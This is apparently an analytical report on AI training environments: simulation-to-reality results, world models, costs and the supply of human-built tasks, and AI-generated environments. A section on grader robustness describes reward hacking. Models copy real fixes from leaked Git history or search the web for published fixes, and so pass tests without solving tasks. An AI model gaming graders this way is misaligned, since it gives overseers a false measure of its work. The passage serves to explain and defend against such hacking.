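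Results vary widely between tasks and methods. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), plain randomization gave a success rate at pick-and-place of 93.2% in simulation and 71.5% in reality. With an AI model guiding the randomization and more kinds of sensor data, the rates were 96.8% and 92.3%. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five models trained only in simulation averaged a 25% success rate on a real arm, with 40% at putting a banana on a plate and 10% at hanging a mug on a rack. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible robot did slightly better in reality than in simulation, with success rates of 76% and 78% on two tasks, compared with 73% on both in simulation.

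### Taking a retractor from a surgeon

In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a design contributes to success outside the simulator. Their robot takes over a retractor from a surgeon's hand. The retractor holds tissue aside during surgery, and the robot has to grasp it without shifting it because any movement may block the surgeon's view.

A scripted program with access to the simulated tool's exact position generated 500 successful demonstrations. The team then interrupted demonstrations partway, nudged the robot off course and had the program plan a new path, which produced another 1,000. They used all 1,500 to train π0, an existing robot-control model. They masked the model's camera images to show only the retractor, which removed the rest of the room, real or simulated. They also added noise to the masks and depth readings to imitate imperfect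 sensors.

For the real-world test, two surgeons each placed a retractor in 25 positions on a dummy abdomen. The team tested several versions of the model in all 50 positions and in 50 simulated ones.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped in reality | Kept the tissue in place in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice at recovering | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half as many grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
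| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The full design succeeded almost as often on the real robot (90%) as in simulation (94%), a difference of two trials. But the simulator was a poor guide to which parts of the design mattered. Removing the mask lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot.

The result has limits. The robot did a single task that took about ten seconds, on a dummy rather than a patient. The model also started from π0, which had already been trained on data from real robots. It kept the tissue in place in 64% of trials with a retractor that it had not seen in training but that had a similar flat shaft, and in 50% with a round-handled one.

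A simulator can be more reliable for comparing systems than for predicting how often they succeed. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five systems on a cheap robot arm and in a detailed simulation of it. The simulation overstated every system's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points but ranked all five correctly. Five systems is a small sample, and Hickok cites a study in which another simulator's rankings agreed only weakly with new real-world trials.

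### Worlds generated by a neural network

Programmers build conventional simulators object by object, which limits how many different worlds they can make. In its Genie 2 announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that a shortage of rich and varied environments had traditionally been a bottleneck in training general agents that act in 3D worlds. World models might remove this bottleneck, because they learn from recordings to predict the results of actions instead of relying on hand-written rules.

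Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, explain how they built one for Minecraft, called Dreamer 4. They had 2,541 hours of recorded play, with the players' mouse movements and key presses. Training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress each video frame into a short code. A second network learned to predict the code for the next frame from earlier frames and the player's action. In training it received codes mixed with random noise and had to recover the originals. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and cleans it up in four passes.
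2. The researchers extended the second network so that it also predicted what a human player would do next and whether a task had succeeded. This gave them an agent that imitated people, and a grader.
3. The agent practiced in the generated world through reinforcement learning, with that grader scoring its attempts, and never acted in the real game.

The agent needed varied experience of failure as well as success. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model to imitate successful recordings, but they trained its predictions only on ordinary recordings, not on the selected successes. Otherwise it might have generated worlds in which things went well too often.

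Most of the recordings did not need a record of the player's actions. Depending on the measure, supplying actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours produced 85 to 100% of the gain in prediction accuracy that came from supplying them for all the hours instead of none. Developers might therefore be able to build world models largely from ordinary video, which is plentiful, combined with a small amount of data that includes actions.

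### How long a generated world holds together

Dreamer 4, a learned simulation of Minecraft, can refer back to only the last 9.6 seconds of play, though that is about six times as long as earlier Minecraft models could. Something that leaves the screen for longer may be different when the player returns, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. People playing inside Dreamer 4 could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. After a player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model often filled in a large structure that nobody had built, so an agent trained in it might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a house.

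Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a far wider range of worlds from a text description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reported that the model's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Duration is still a problem, as Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects can drift or change. The page also lists interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem, which rules out most tasks involving social interaction for now.

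A simulation can also look realistic without behaving realistically. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li divides world models into "renderers", which produce convincing images, "simulators", which faithfully represent the physical structure of a world, and "planners", which predict what a robot should do. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Li considers renderers the most commercially viable today but does not trust them to teach robots much.

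Generated worlds are expensive to run compared with ordinary programs. Dreamer 4 generates Minecraft at 21 frames a second on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which is just above the game's own rate of 20. At $3 per GPU-hour, an hour of generated Minecraft costs about $3, while the real game runs on a home computer. Reflection's training run used a hundred million rollouts, and if each were an hour of generated Minecraft, they would cost about $300 million. Generating many worlds at once on each chip would probably reduce this, and shorter rollouts certainly would. But the environment would still account for more of the training bill than the few percent it does with software. Hafner and colleagues say that broader models such as Genie 3 often need many GPUs to run a single scene in real time.

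The extra cost is worth paying when the alternative is using a real robot, car or laboratory. Waymo (2026) uses a model built on Genie 3 to generate camera and laser-sensor data for rare events that no company would want to stage thousands of times on public roads, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way.

### What agents have learned there

Hafner and colleagues tested their agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, and it found a diamond in 0.7% of them. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions on average to find one. Earlier agents had found diamonds by practicing in the real game, but none had done so from recordings alone. Practice in the generated world helped most with the hardest steps. The agent made an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a general vision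 and language model and only imitated people.

This is good evidence that skills learned in a generated world can carry over to the original. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, because Minecraft has simple rules and the researchers had thousands of hours of recordings of it.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini language model. In one experiment, the agent practiced in city scenes generated by Genie 3, with another Gemini model scoring its attempts. It improved at nearly all the practice tasks, and at most of the test tasks in generated natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. However, Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes and Gemini graded the attempts in both, so the experiment cannot show whether the skills would work in a real forest.

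### Whether learning algorithms carry over better than models

Developers may not need good simulations of every kind of work, because a learning algorithm developed on some tasks may also work on others. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that people confuse a trained model with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can learn both games. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

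On this view, companies would first automate AI research. The automated researchers would use tasks that run on computers to develop an algorithm that learns from as little experience as a person does. Companies would then give the algorithm a modest amount of real data from each occupation. A poor simulation of nursing would hardly matter, because no model would have to learn nursing from it.

Forethought's premise that trained models transfer poorly to new tasks is only partly right. Xi and colleagues found that training in one environment did little to improve performance in others, and Gemini models with no training in games completed only 3.2 to 7.0% of the tasks in the *SIMA 2* tests. But the best system in Hickok's benchmark was a general language model that wrote code to direct a robot arm and left the grasping to a specialized model. It scored 83% in simulation, against about 61%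 for the best specialized models alone, and 64% against 53% on the real arm. When it controlled the arm directly, it succeeded only 35% of the time in a smaller simulated sample, which suggests that its knowledge and planning transferred but its motor control did not. If models transfer better than Forethought assumes, they need less new data, which makes a long delay less likely.

The claim that learning algorithms carry over well is more important. Forethought's examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it will learn quickly in each. AlphaZero needs an exact simulator of the rules and an enormous number of games, and a hospital can provide no equivalent of either. Transformers needed large new datasets to work with images and robots.

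People learn quickly in many fields, but human learning evolved amid real friction, weather, allies and rivals. Its success at physics or accounting therefore shows transfer from one part of the real world to another, while Forethought's argument depends on transfer from computer simulations to the physical world. People have also designed most jobs, tools and textbooks to suit how they learn.

Forethought replies that evolution did not select for an algorithm that would work elsewhere, while AI companies could measure transfer and select for it. This is a real advantage. There is also some direct evidence that a learning method can work in unfamiliar settings. *SIMA 2* tested its agent in a survival game the agent had never seen, with Gemini scoring its attempts at a fixed set of tasks. The agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first, and at all of them after several rounds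 of practice. However, no single learning method was best in every environment in the *AutoEnv* experiments.

### Finding and checking such an algorithm

Learning from little data is possible, since human brains do it. Forethought suggests several ways AI could match them, including better training algorithms, models that learn within a single long session, and artificial data that lets models learn more from each real example. It is unsure whether training from scratch will become efficient enough, but expects some combination of these methods to work. This also depends on AI research being automated first, and Forethought accepts that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay that automation. Under Forethought's argument, environments could therefore delay this first step even if they don't delay later ones.

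Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and testing it on very different ones, such as the video game World of Warcraft or a government's old computer systems. Developers would add a few real-world tasks and repeat the process until they found an algorithm that transferred well.

However, digital tasks are alike in that they are usually quick to repeat, easy to reset and fully recorded. An algorithm could come to depend on these features and still pass every digital test. The retractor experiments show how misleading simulated tests can be. A developer going by the simulated grasp rate would have chosen the version without the mask (88%) over the one without recovery practice (80%). In real trials, the version without the mask grasped the tool 22% of the time, and the one without recovery practice 78%.

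The same experiments also support Forethought, because 50 real trials were enough to expose the problem. A few real-world tests may well be enough, as long as they differ in the ways that matter. But they could take a while, because although a grasp takes ten seconds, finding out whether an algorithm can learn a job takes as long as learning the job. If that is three months, and developers need four rounds of corrections, testing takes a year, however many jobs they test at once. That is a modest delay compared with the decades it might take to simulate every occupation well.

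Forethought's estimate of the data needed afterwards looks reasonable for common jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. But recordings of competent people may contain few serious mistakes, and a learner has to know how to recover from its own. In the retractor experiments, adding recovery practice raised the share of trials in which the tissue stayed in place from 34% to 78%. For dangerous work, developers might still need a simulator for this practice.

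Companies might refuse to share recordings that reveal how they work. Forethought expects AI developers to offer these companies high prices, or models that their competitors can't use. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in AI research. Hospitals, schools and governments face less competition and could take much longer.

### Whether AI research comes first

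AI research is unusually well suited to training in environments because a model can practice on the real work instead of a simulation of it. A model that practices improving a training method uses the same code and chips as a human researcher, and the company training it can observe every stage of the work. The main difficulties are the cost of the chips, the long wait for results, and the shortage of data on what Forethought calls research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth trying. Better physics engines or more lifelike simulated people would do little to reduce these difficulties.

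Automating AI research would not by itself make AI transformative, because AI would also have to change the wider world. Some of that change could come from work done entirely on computers, and people could do physical work under an AI's direction while robots improved. Drug development and manufacturing would still have to wait for experiments and construction, and better simulators would remove only part of that wait.

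Physical and social simulation would matter more if AI research proved hard to automate, or if automating it brought only slow gains. Developers would then have to teach models like today's one occupation at a time, with far more data for each. They could already build most of the environments for computer work, but for nursing, plumbing or running a school they would need either much better simulators or years of supervised practice in real workplaces.

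## Environments built by people: price, supply and quality

For computer work, an AI company can pay engineers and experts to build environments. If it could get as many good ones as it wanted within a few months, their supply would hardly affect when transformative AI arrives. Buyers and sellers keep most contracts secret, and the best public evidence on the market comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, from startups that sell environments, leading AI companies, and smaller, newer developers. The sample is small, and the sellers in it benefit if customers believe good environments are hard to make.

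### What environments and tasks cost

Most of the prices interviewees gave for a single task were between $200 and $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000, but one founder called that rare. The environment can be a separate expense. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack, an office messaging program.

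These copies are cheaper than they look because one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $67 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000. Copies also stay useful longer than tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that AI companies buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would have cost about $10 million.

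Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much if the seller agrees not to supply anyone else. A company that is willing to train on the same tasks as its competitors can therefore buy several times as many for the same money.

A few million dollars may be enough to improve a large model noticeably. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks to train an open model with 397 billion parameters. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor sells this kind of work and reported the result itself, so the gain may not be typical.

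### What makes a task usable

A model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2%. At that rate, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. At 0.2%, the chance is 12%.

A pass-or-fail score carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 2% pass rate, it carries only about 0.14 bits on average. On the hardest tasks that leading models solve half the time, an attempt would take more than a million tokens to yield that one bit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

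If a model never passes a task, the task may be too hard for it, or it may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or a test is wrong. One founder's solution is to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer. This settles which is true, but the company has to pay for the work twice.

A collection of tasks also needs a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may become able to solve the hardest ones later. Developers might discard a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of its attempts. Another interviewee wanted tasks that draw on shared skills, so that practice at one helps with others.

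Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality. Models can fool graders through Git, a program that records every change to a software project. If a builder makes a task by returning a project to its state before a bug fix but forgets to remove the later history, the model can find the real fix in Git's records and copy it. All the tests pass, so the grader gives full marks. Training then reinforces looking up the answer, and the model learns little about debugging.

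Models have done this on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks. The flaw is also common in training environments. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo-V2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs. A leak does harm only if the model finds it, but a model makes a huge number of attempts during training. If a few of them happen to find the answer, their high scores make the behavior more common.

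A builder who thinks to delete the history can do so easily, but the model may then search the web for the published fix instead. Cutting off internet access prevents that, but it can make correct solutions fail, as Amazon's engineers found with their sandboxes. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

Even a grader that no model can trick may reward mediocre work, such as a badly designed program that passes every test. Plato, a startup that pays professionals to rebuild their jobs as simulations, tries to deal with both trickery and mediocre work by checking how an agent reached its result and whether it followed the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). For these checks, someone must write down the job's rules, including those that experienced workers follow without thinking.

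### Why checking is harder than hiring

One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the main bottleneck, and said that finding experts was not especially hard. A task about corporate tax has to be written by someone who knows the subject, but a company can verify that a person is a tax accountant by looking at their qualifications. Judging the accountant's task requires examining it closely, and some flaws appear only when a strong model has attempted the task many times.

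Contractors who earn a fixed fee per task can also earn more by having a language model write the tasks and submitting them unchecked. A researcher at one of the newer developers described motivating contractors and making sure they had really verified their work as the grunt work of the business. A researcher at an AI company similarly complained that builders often use AI to copy websites quickly, and that many of the copies are too buggy to be useful.

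Supervisors are scarcer than experts because they need an unusual combination of knowledge: how people use the software, what current models get wrong, and how a model might cheat. Interviewees thought that people who write tasks need knowledge of the field and long experience with models more than training in machine learning. Few people had this experience in 2025, but more should gain it as more professionals use AI daily.

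Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic works with more than a dozen, which probably keeps prices down but leaves it with many suppliers. To manage them, it has required most to use particular sandbox frameworks and has been building a platform for dealing with them. OpenAI buys from fewer companies and is assembling its own team to build environments, which avoids paying the sellers' profit margins.

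Some environments may be poor because companies choose to assign too few people to checking them. CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, write that Chinese AI companies do this because project leaders want to avoid delays and to keep their senior researchers working on making models more capable. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit environments for these companies, so they have a stake in this explanation. If they are right, these companies could get better environments fairly quickly by reassigning existing staff.

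### How much a task is worth

Erdil and colleagues argued in August 2025 that AI companies were about to spend far more on each task. Their figure of $2,400 for the computation used on one demanding task starts from the $15 per million tokens that the company xAI charged for the output of its model Grok 4. A company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at such a price. An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, and the most advanced training tasks of the time took about 100,000. Since these lengths were growing fivefold a year, the three authors projected 500,000 tokens within a year. They took the number of attempts per run, 64, from the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and assumed that a company uses each task in five runs:

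500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

At the 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, five runs cost $480 in total, which is why they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than about $500 for a task.

They reason that a bad task wastes the computation a company spends on it. Suppose a task costs $100 and the company spends $2,400 on computation to train with it. Replacing it with a better task that costs $1,000 raises the total from $2,500 to $3,400, or by 36%, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If computation were only $100 per task, the same replacement would raise the total from $200 to $1,100, and the model would have to learn at least 5.5 times as much. So as companies use more computation on each task, it makes sense for them to pay more for the task.

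This is a good argument against buying the cheapest tasks, but it doesn't show that spending on tasks should come close to spending on computation. That depends on how much a task improves when a company pays more for it. Erdil and colleagues compare a cheap task to cheap tires on a Ferrari, but even the best tires cost a small fraction of what the car does. Their company, Mechanize, sells elaborate environments, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs building them.

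They predicted that within about a year, companies would favor quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected leading companies to move away from tasks that programs generate or low-paid contractors write. Reflection, however, used AI agents in 2026 to build a training set of nearly a million tasks, which would have cost about $2.4 billion at $2,400 each. Interviewees in January 2026, less than halfway through the predicted year, reported prices of only $200 to $2,000 per task. The predicted price may hold for the most demanding tasks, but it looks too high for typical ones.

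### A lower estimate

Two weeks after the Mechanize essay, Greenblatt estimated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that the computation for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. At his prices of $0.10 to $1 per rollout, Mechanize's assumed 320 rollouts would cost $32 to $320 instead of $2,400.

When a reader asked why his figure was lower, Greenblatt replied that companies train on many smaller tasks as well as the hardest ones, and that models don't need long reasoning for most of them. He added that the prices AI companies charge customers include a markup, which could easily triple the apparent cost of computation. Removing a threefold markup would cut Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout to $2.50, and shorter rollouts could account for the rest of the difference. Greenblatt agreed that spending per task would rise, but thought Mechanize's estimate of the average a year ahead was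 perhaps ten or more times too high.

Another reader of Redwood Research's blog thought that even Greenblatt's figure was 10 to 100 times too low. They assumed about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 in total. That could be right for an office program that supports hundreds of tasks and stays in use throughout training, but it is far too many for a single bug fix, since Reflection's training run averaged about 100 rollouts per task.

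Greenblatt also worked out what a large budget could buy. He guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in total in 2025, and thought a company could reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. That would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. Each $100 environment would get about one hour of a decent software engineer's time. But engineers often build many similar environments at once, and a batch of 1,000 would have a budget of $100,000, enough for months of work on what the environments have in common.

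He nonetheless expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning computation, and would not have been surprised by an even larger gap. Anyone with the money can buy more chips from an established industry, but nobody had a comparable way to produce more good environments quickly.

### Plans and actual spending

The most widely quoted figure for spending on environments is a planned amount. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Anthropic has not published what it actually spent, but the accounts it released in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, narrow the range of possible amounts.

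Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company's operating costs for the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. This included $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. The remaining $1.7 billion or so probably includes environments from outside suppliers. If Anthropic had followed its reported plan, it would have spent about $500 million on these environments in those six months, or 6% of its computing and infrastructure costs. Even the whole $1.7 billion would be 19%. These figures exclude the pay of Anthropic employees who build environments, which counts as staff costs.

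Much of Anthropic's spending on computation goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training and $2.7 billion on computation for serving customers. If the split was the same in early 2026, research and training cost about $5.4 billion, and $500 million of environments would be about 9% of that. Only part of this computation goes to reinforcement learning, so the ratio Greenblatt had in mind would be higher.

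OpenAI's spending on environments is even less clear. According to a leaked financial statement discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the company's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on training data but give no amount for either company.

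Most other large figures for this market cover human data in general, which includes labeling images, comparing a model's answers, writing examples for it to imitate, and building environments.

| Spending or revenue | Amount | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Environments | Under discussion | Barber and Denain |
| micro1, a training-data company | $1 billion | Company data for building environments | Announced plan | Stanciuc |
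| Surge, a data supplier, yearly revenue | About $1 billion | Human data in general | Outside estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
| Scale AI, a data supplier, 2024 revenue | Over $1.4 billion | Human data in general | Outside estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
| Six largest Chinese AI companies, per year | About $500 million | Human data from US suppliers | Secondhand estimate | EconoTimes |

The Chinese estimate has passed through several hands. Executives at Tencent and ByteDance gave it to two entrepreneurs, who told *Forbes*.

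### Money, people or management

Money does not limit the leading companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion in computing costs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure. By either count, another billion dollars for environments would be a minor expense.

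Smaller developers have much less to spend. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, including $142 million on computation for research and training. It could not buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, which would cost $1 billion. But it can buy tasks that sellers also offer to others, and smaller developers' limited budgets would not delay transformative AI if a leading company built it first.

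Cost could limit even leading companies if their models had to practice in real laboratories. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at a single task would cost $32,000, and a training run with 100,000 such tasks would cost $3.2 billion.

There are probably enough skilled people for most kinds of computer work. At $100 an hour, $1 billion buys 10 million hours, or a year's work from about 5,000 full-time employees. That is a tiny fraction of the world's software engineers, accountants and lawyers. Skilled people are scarcer in narrow specialties, especially AI research, where the people who could write the best tasks are often the ones whose time AI companies value most.

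Management is a more convincing limit. Organizing 5,000 people to produce tasks that strong models can't cheat on requires layers of reviewers, which a supplier with 20 employees can't add quickly. Computing budgets are growing very fast. Anthropic's computing costs, for example, were 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If the number of good tasks had to grow at the same rate, suppliers would have to nearly quadruple their output every year without lowering quality, and would probably fall behind.

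The companies that build environments should be able to catch up with demand eventually. Greenblatt guessed that engineers need around a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments, far less time than it takes to build a data center. Building an organization that can make thousands of them well takes longer. Scale AI and Surge have shown that a company can manage about a billion dollars of human data work a year, although much of that work is easier to check than an environment. A company that is short of tasks can also reuse its existing ones more, though this is less efficient, or let AI models do more of the building. For computer work with results that experts can check, a shortage of good environments therefore seems more likely to slow progress by months or a few years than by decades.

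Hiring more managers would not solve the problem for work that nobody knows how to grade. A reviewer can find a leaked answer or a missing file, but experts may disagree about whether a research idea was promising or a business strategy was wise, and the results may take years to appear. Paying $20,000 for such a task would buy a more careful opinion, but the model would still learn to satisfy the person who gave that opinion.

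## Environments generated by AI

Automated environment generation is the use of programs or AI models to create environments, tasks and graders with little human work. *EnvScaler*, which uses a language model to write small training environments, reports an average cost of $1.02 per environment and 6 cents per task, while most of the human-made tasks in Barber and Denain's interviews cost $200 to $2,000. If models learned nearly as much from the AI-generated ones, companies could have as many as they wanted, and a shortage of experts and supervisors would hardly matter. Automated generation has already made some kinds of environment plentiful, especially for coding and office-style software use, but it has done much less for work whose results are hard to check.

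### From random levels to written worlds

Programs that vary an environment are older than language models. Video games have long used them to create new mazes and dungeons, and AI researchers adopted them because agents tend to memorize a fixed set of levels. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 16 games with practically unlimited levels. Its programs choose levels at random, regardless of what the agent can already do.

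POET, which researchers at Uber built in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that cross them, so the difficulty adapts to the walkers. It makes a small random change to a course, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tests walkers from one course on the others. Some of the courses were so hard that walkers trained on them from scratch never learned to cross them.

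DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied a similar principle to 3D worlds. A program generated both the landscape and the rules of a game, such as hide and seek or a race to hold an object, and the training system picked games that suited the agent at each stage. But people had decided in advance what an XLand world could contain, so every game combined the same kinds of objects and goals.

Language models remove that restriction, since they can write the rules of a pharmacy's stock system as easily as those of an airline's booking desk. Developers can have a model write a program that serves as the environment, or have the model simulate the environment by generating the result of each action. *SynthTools* (2025) takes the second approach, with 6,800 environments, 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to simulate environments. Training an agent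 in 4,000 simulated environments of a kind the simulator had not been trained on raised the agent's scores on two tests of computer-assistant work by 4.3 and 7.1 points.

A model simulating a shop may lose track of an order that the agent canceled ten steps earlier, whereas a program stores the cancellation in a database. *EnvScaler* gives this kind of inconsistency as a reason to have the model write programs instead.

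### How EnvScaler builds an environment

The process starts with two public collections of tasks for tool-using models. A language model discards every task that doesn't depend on a system with its own stored data, then describes the system that each remaining task implies. For example, a request to cancel an order implies a shop with customers, products and orders. The process then removes near-duplicate descriptions.

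Next, the model plans what data the system stores, what rules it follows and what operations it allows, and turns the plan into a Python program. Each operation, such as listing users or sending a message, becomes a tool the agent can call. A script joins the pieces and discards any program with syntax errors. The average environment has about 19 tools, 21 kinds of stored data and 5 rules.

Two AI agents then test the program. One cannot see the code and calls the tools as a user would, sometimes with requests that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code and judges whether the result and the changes to the stored data are correct. The process keeps an environment only if at least 85 of 100 calls behave correctly. This left 191 environments.

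To create a task, the model first fills the database and then writes a request that fits the data, so that the task never involves cancelling an order that doesn't exist. It breaks the request into a checklist and writes a short function for each item, which inspects the database after the attempt and returns true or false. The score is the share of items that return true, regardless of which tools the agent used or in what order. An agent that meets three of four conditions gets 0.75. In some attempts, another language model plays the user and gives details only when the agent asks for them.

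The 191 environments have about 7,000 tasks. At the reported averages, the collection would cost about $640, or 9 cents per task, not counting the environments that failed. Testing accounts for three quarters of an environment's cost, although the testing agents use smaller and cheaper models than the agents that write the code.

### Starting from an answer or a request

*ASTRA* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese property platform Beike, builds environments from questions with known answers. A model breaks each question into steps. Finding the warmest of three cities, for instance, takes three weather lookups. The model writes a small tool for each step, and the system runs the tool and keeps it only if its output contains the known answer. The system then merges tools that do the same job, so one weather tool covers all three cities. During training, the agent also sees irrelevant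 tools, and its score falls if it makes needless calls.

These tools are easier to verify than EnvScaler's because the answers are known, but the resulting environments are simpler. A tool only has to handle the questions it was built around, whereas an agent in EnvScaler's shop can change the stored orders and must then work with the changed orders.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) starts from a request in plain language, such as ten email tasks of medium difficulty. One model turns the request into a list of actions, objects and constraints. Another writes the task, the starting data and the scoring rules. A validator then checks that the scoring rules don't contradict each other, that the task covers everything in the request, and that an agent could solve it. If a check fails, the system tries again up to three times. The grader relies mainly on the simulated services' records, so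 an agent gets no credit for merely claiming to have sent an email. An AI judge can decide up to 55% of the score.

Li and colleagues used AI to generate 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each. An AI judge rated them slightly clearer and more coherent than 104 human-written environments. The team used the environments to test agents, not to train them, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much a model would learn from these environments.

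### What models gained

The table shows scores before and after training for five open models from the Qwen3 family. The three smaller models trained in environments from *EnvScaler*, and the two larger ones trained in environments from *ASTRA*. In all three tests, models complete tasks by calling tools over many steps. The smaller models' customer service scores come from an older version of that test.

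| Model | BFCL multi-turn | Customer service (τ-Bench or τ²-Bench) | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8 → 23.0 | 12.5 → 16.3 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.4 → 38.0 | 33.4 → 41.1 | 55.3 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 41.9 | 38.2 → 44.8 | 60.0 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5 → 58.1 | 46.1 → 57.7 | 51.7 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.6 → 64.3 | 49.7 → 63.7 | 59.8 → 71.9 |

Part of each gain comes from imitation. The three smaller models first learned to imitate about 9,000 recorded attempts by a larger model in 140 of the environments, then practiced by reinforcement learning in the other 51. For the 8-billion-parameter model, imitation accounted for about 8 of the 13 points gained on BFCL. But reinforcement learning without imitation raised its score by nearly 9 points, so the environments were useful for practice as well. The smallest model gained only 2.4 points that way, probably because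 it rarely succeeded.

After both kinds of training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.9 on BFCL, slightly above the 40.0 scored by GPT-4.1, one of the models that had written its training environments. It still scored lower than GPT-4.1 on the other two tests.

All of these scores compare a trained model with the same model before training. They don't show whether training on the same number of human-made environments would have improved it more.

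### An equal number of real, generated and adapted environments

In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind while testing a third option. Their system changes how the agent encounters an existing environment, without altering the environment or its grader. In one simulated household, the agent has to put a clean mug on the desk. An adapted version might hide the mug in a drawer, cut short the description of the room, or add another chore. An AI model studies the agent's attempts for a weakness and writes a change that targets it. It keeps the change only if new attempts show that the task is still solvable but not too easy. POET used much the same test, but its changes were random.

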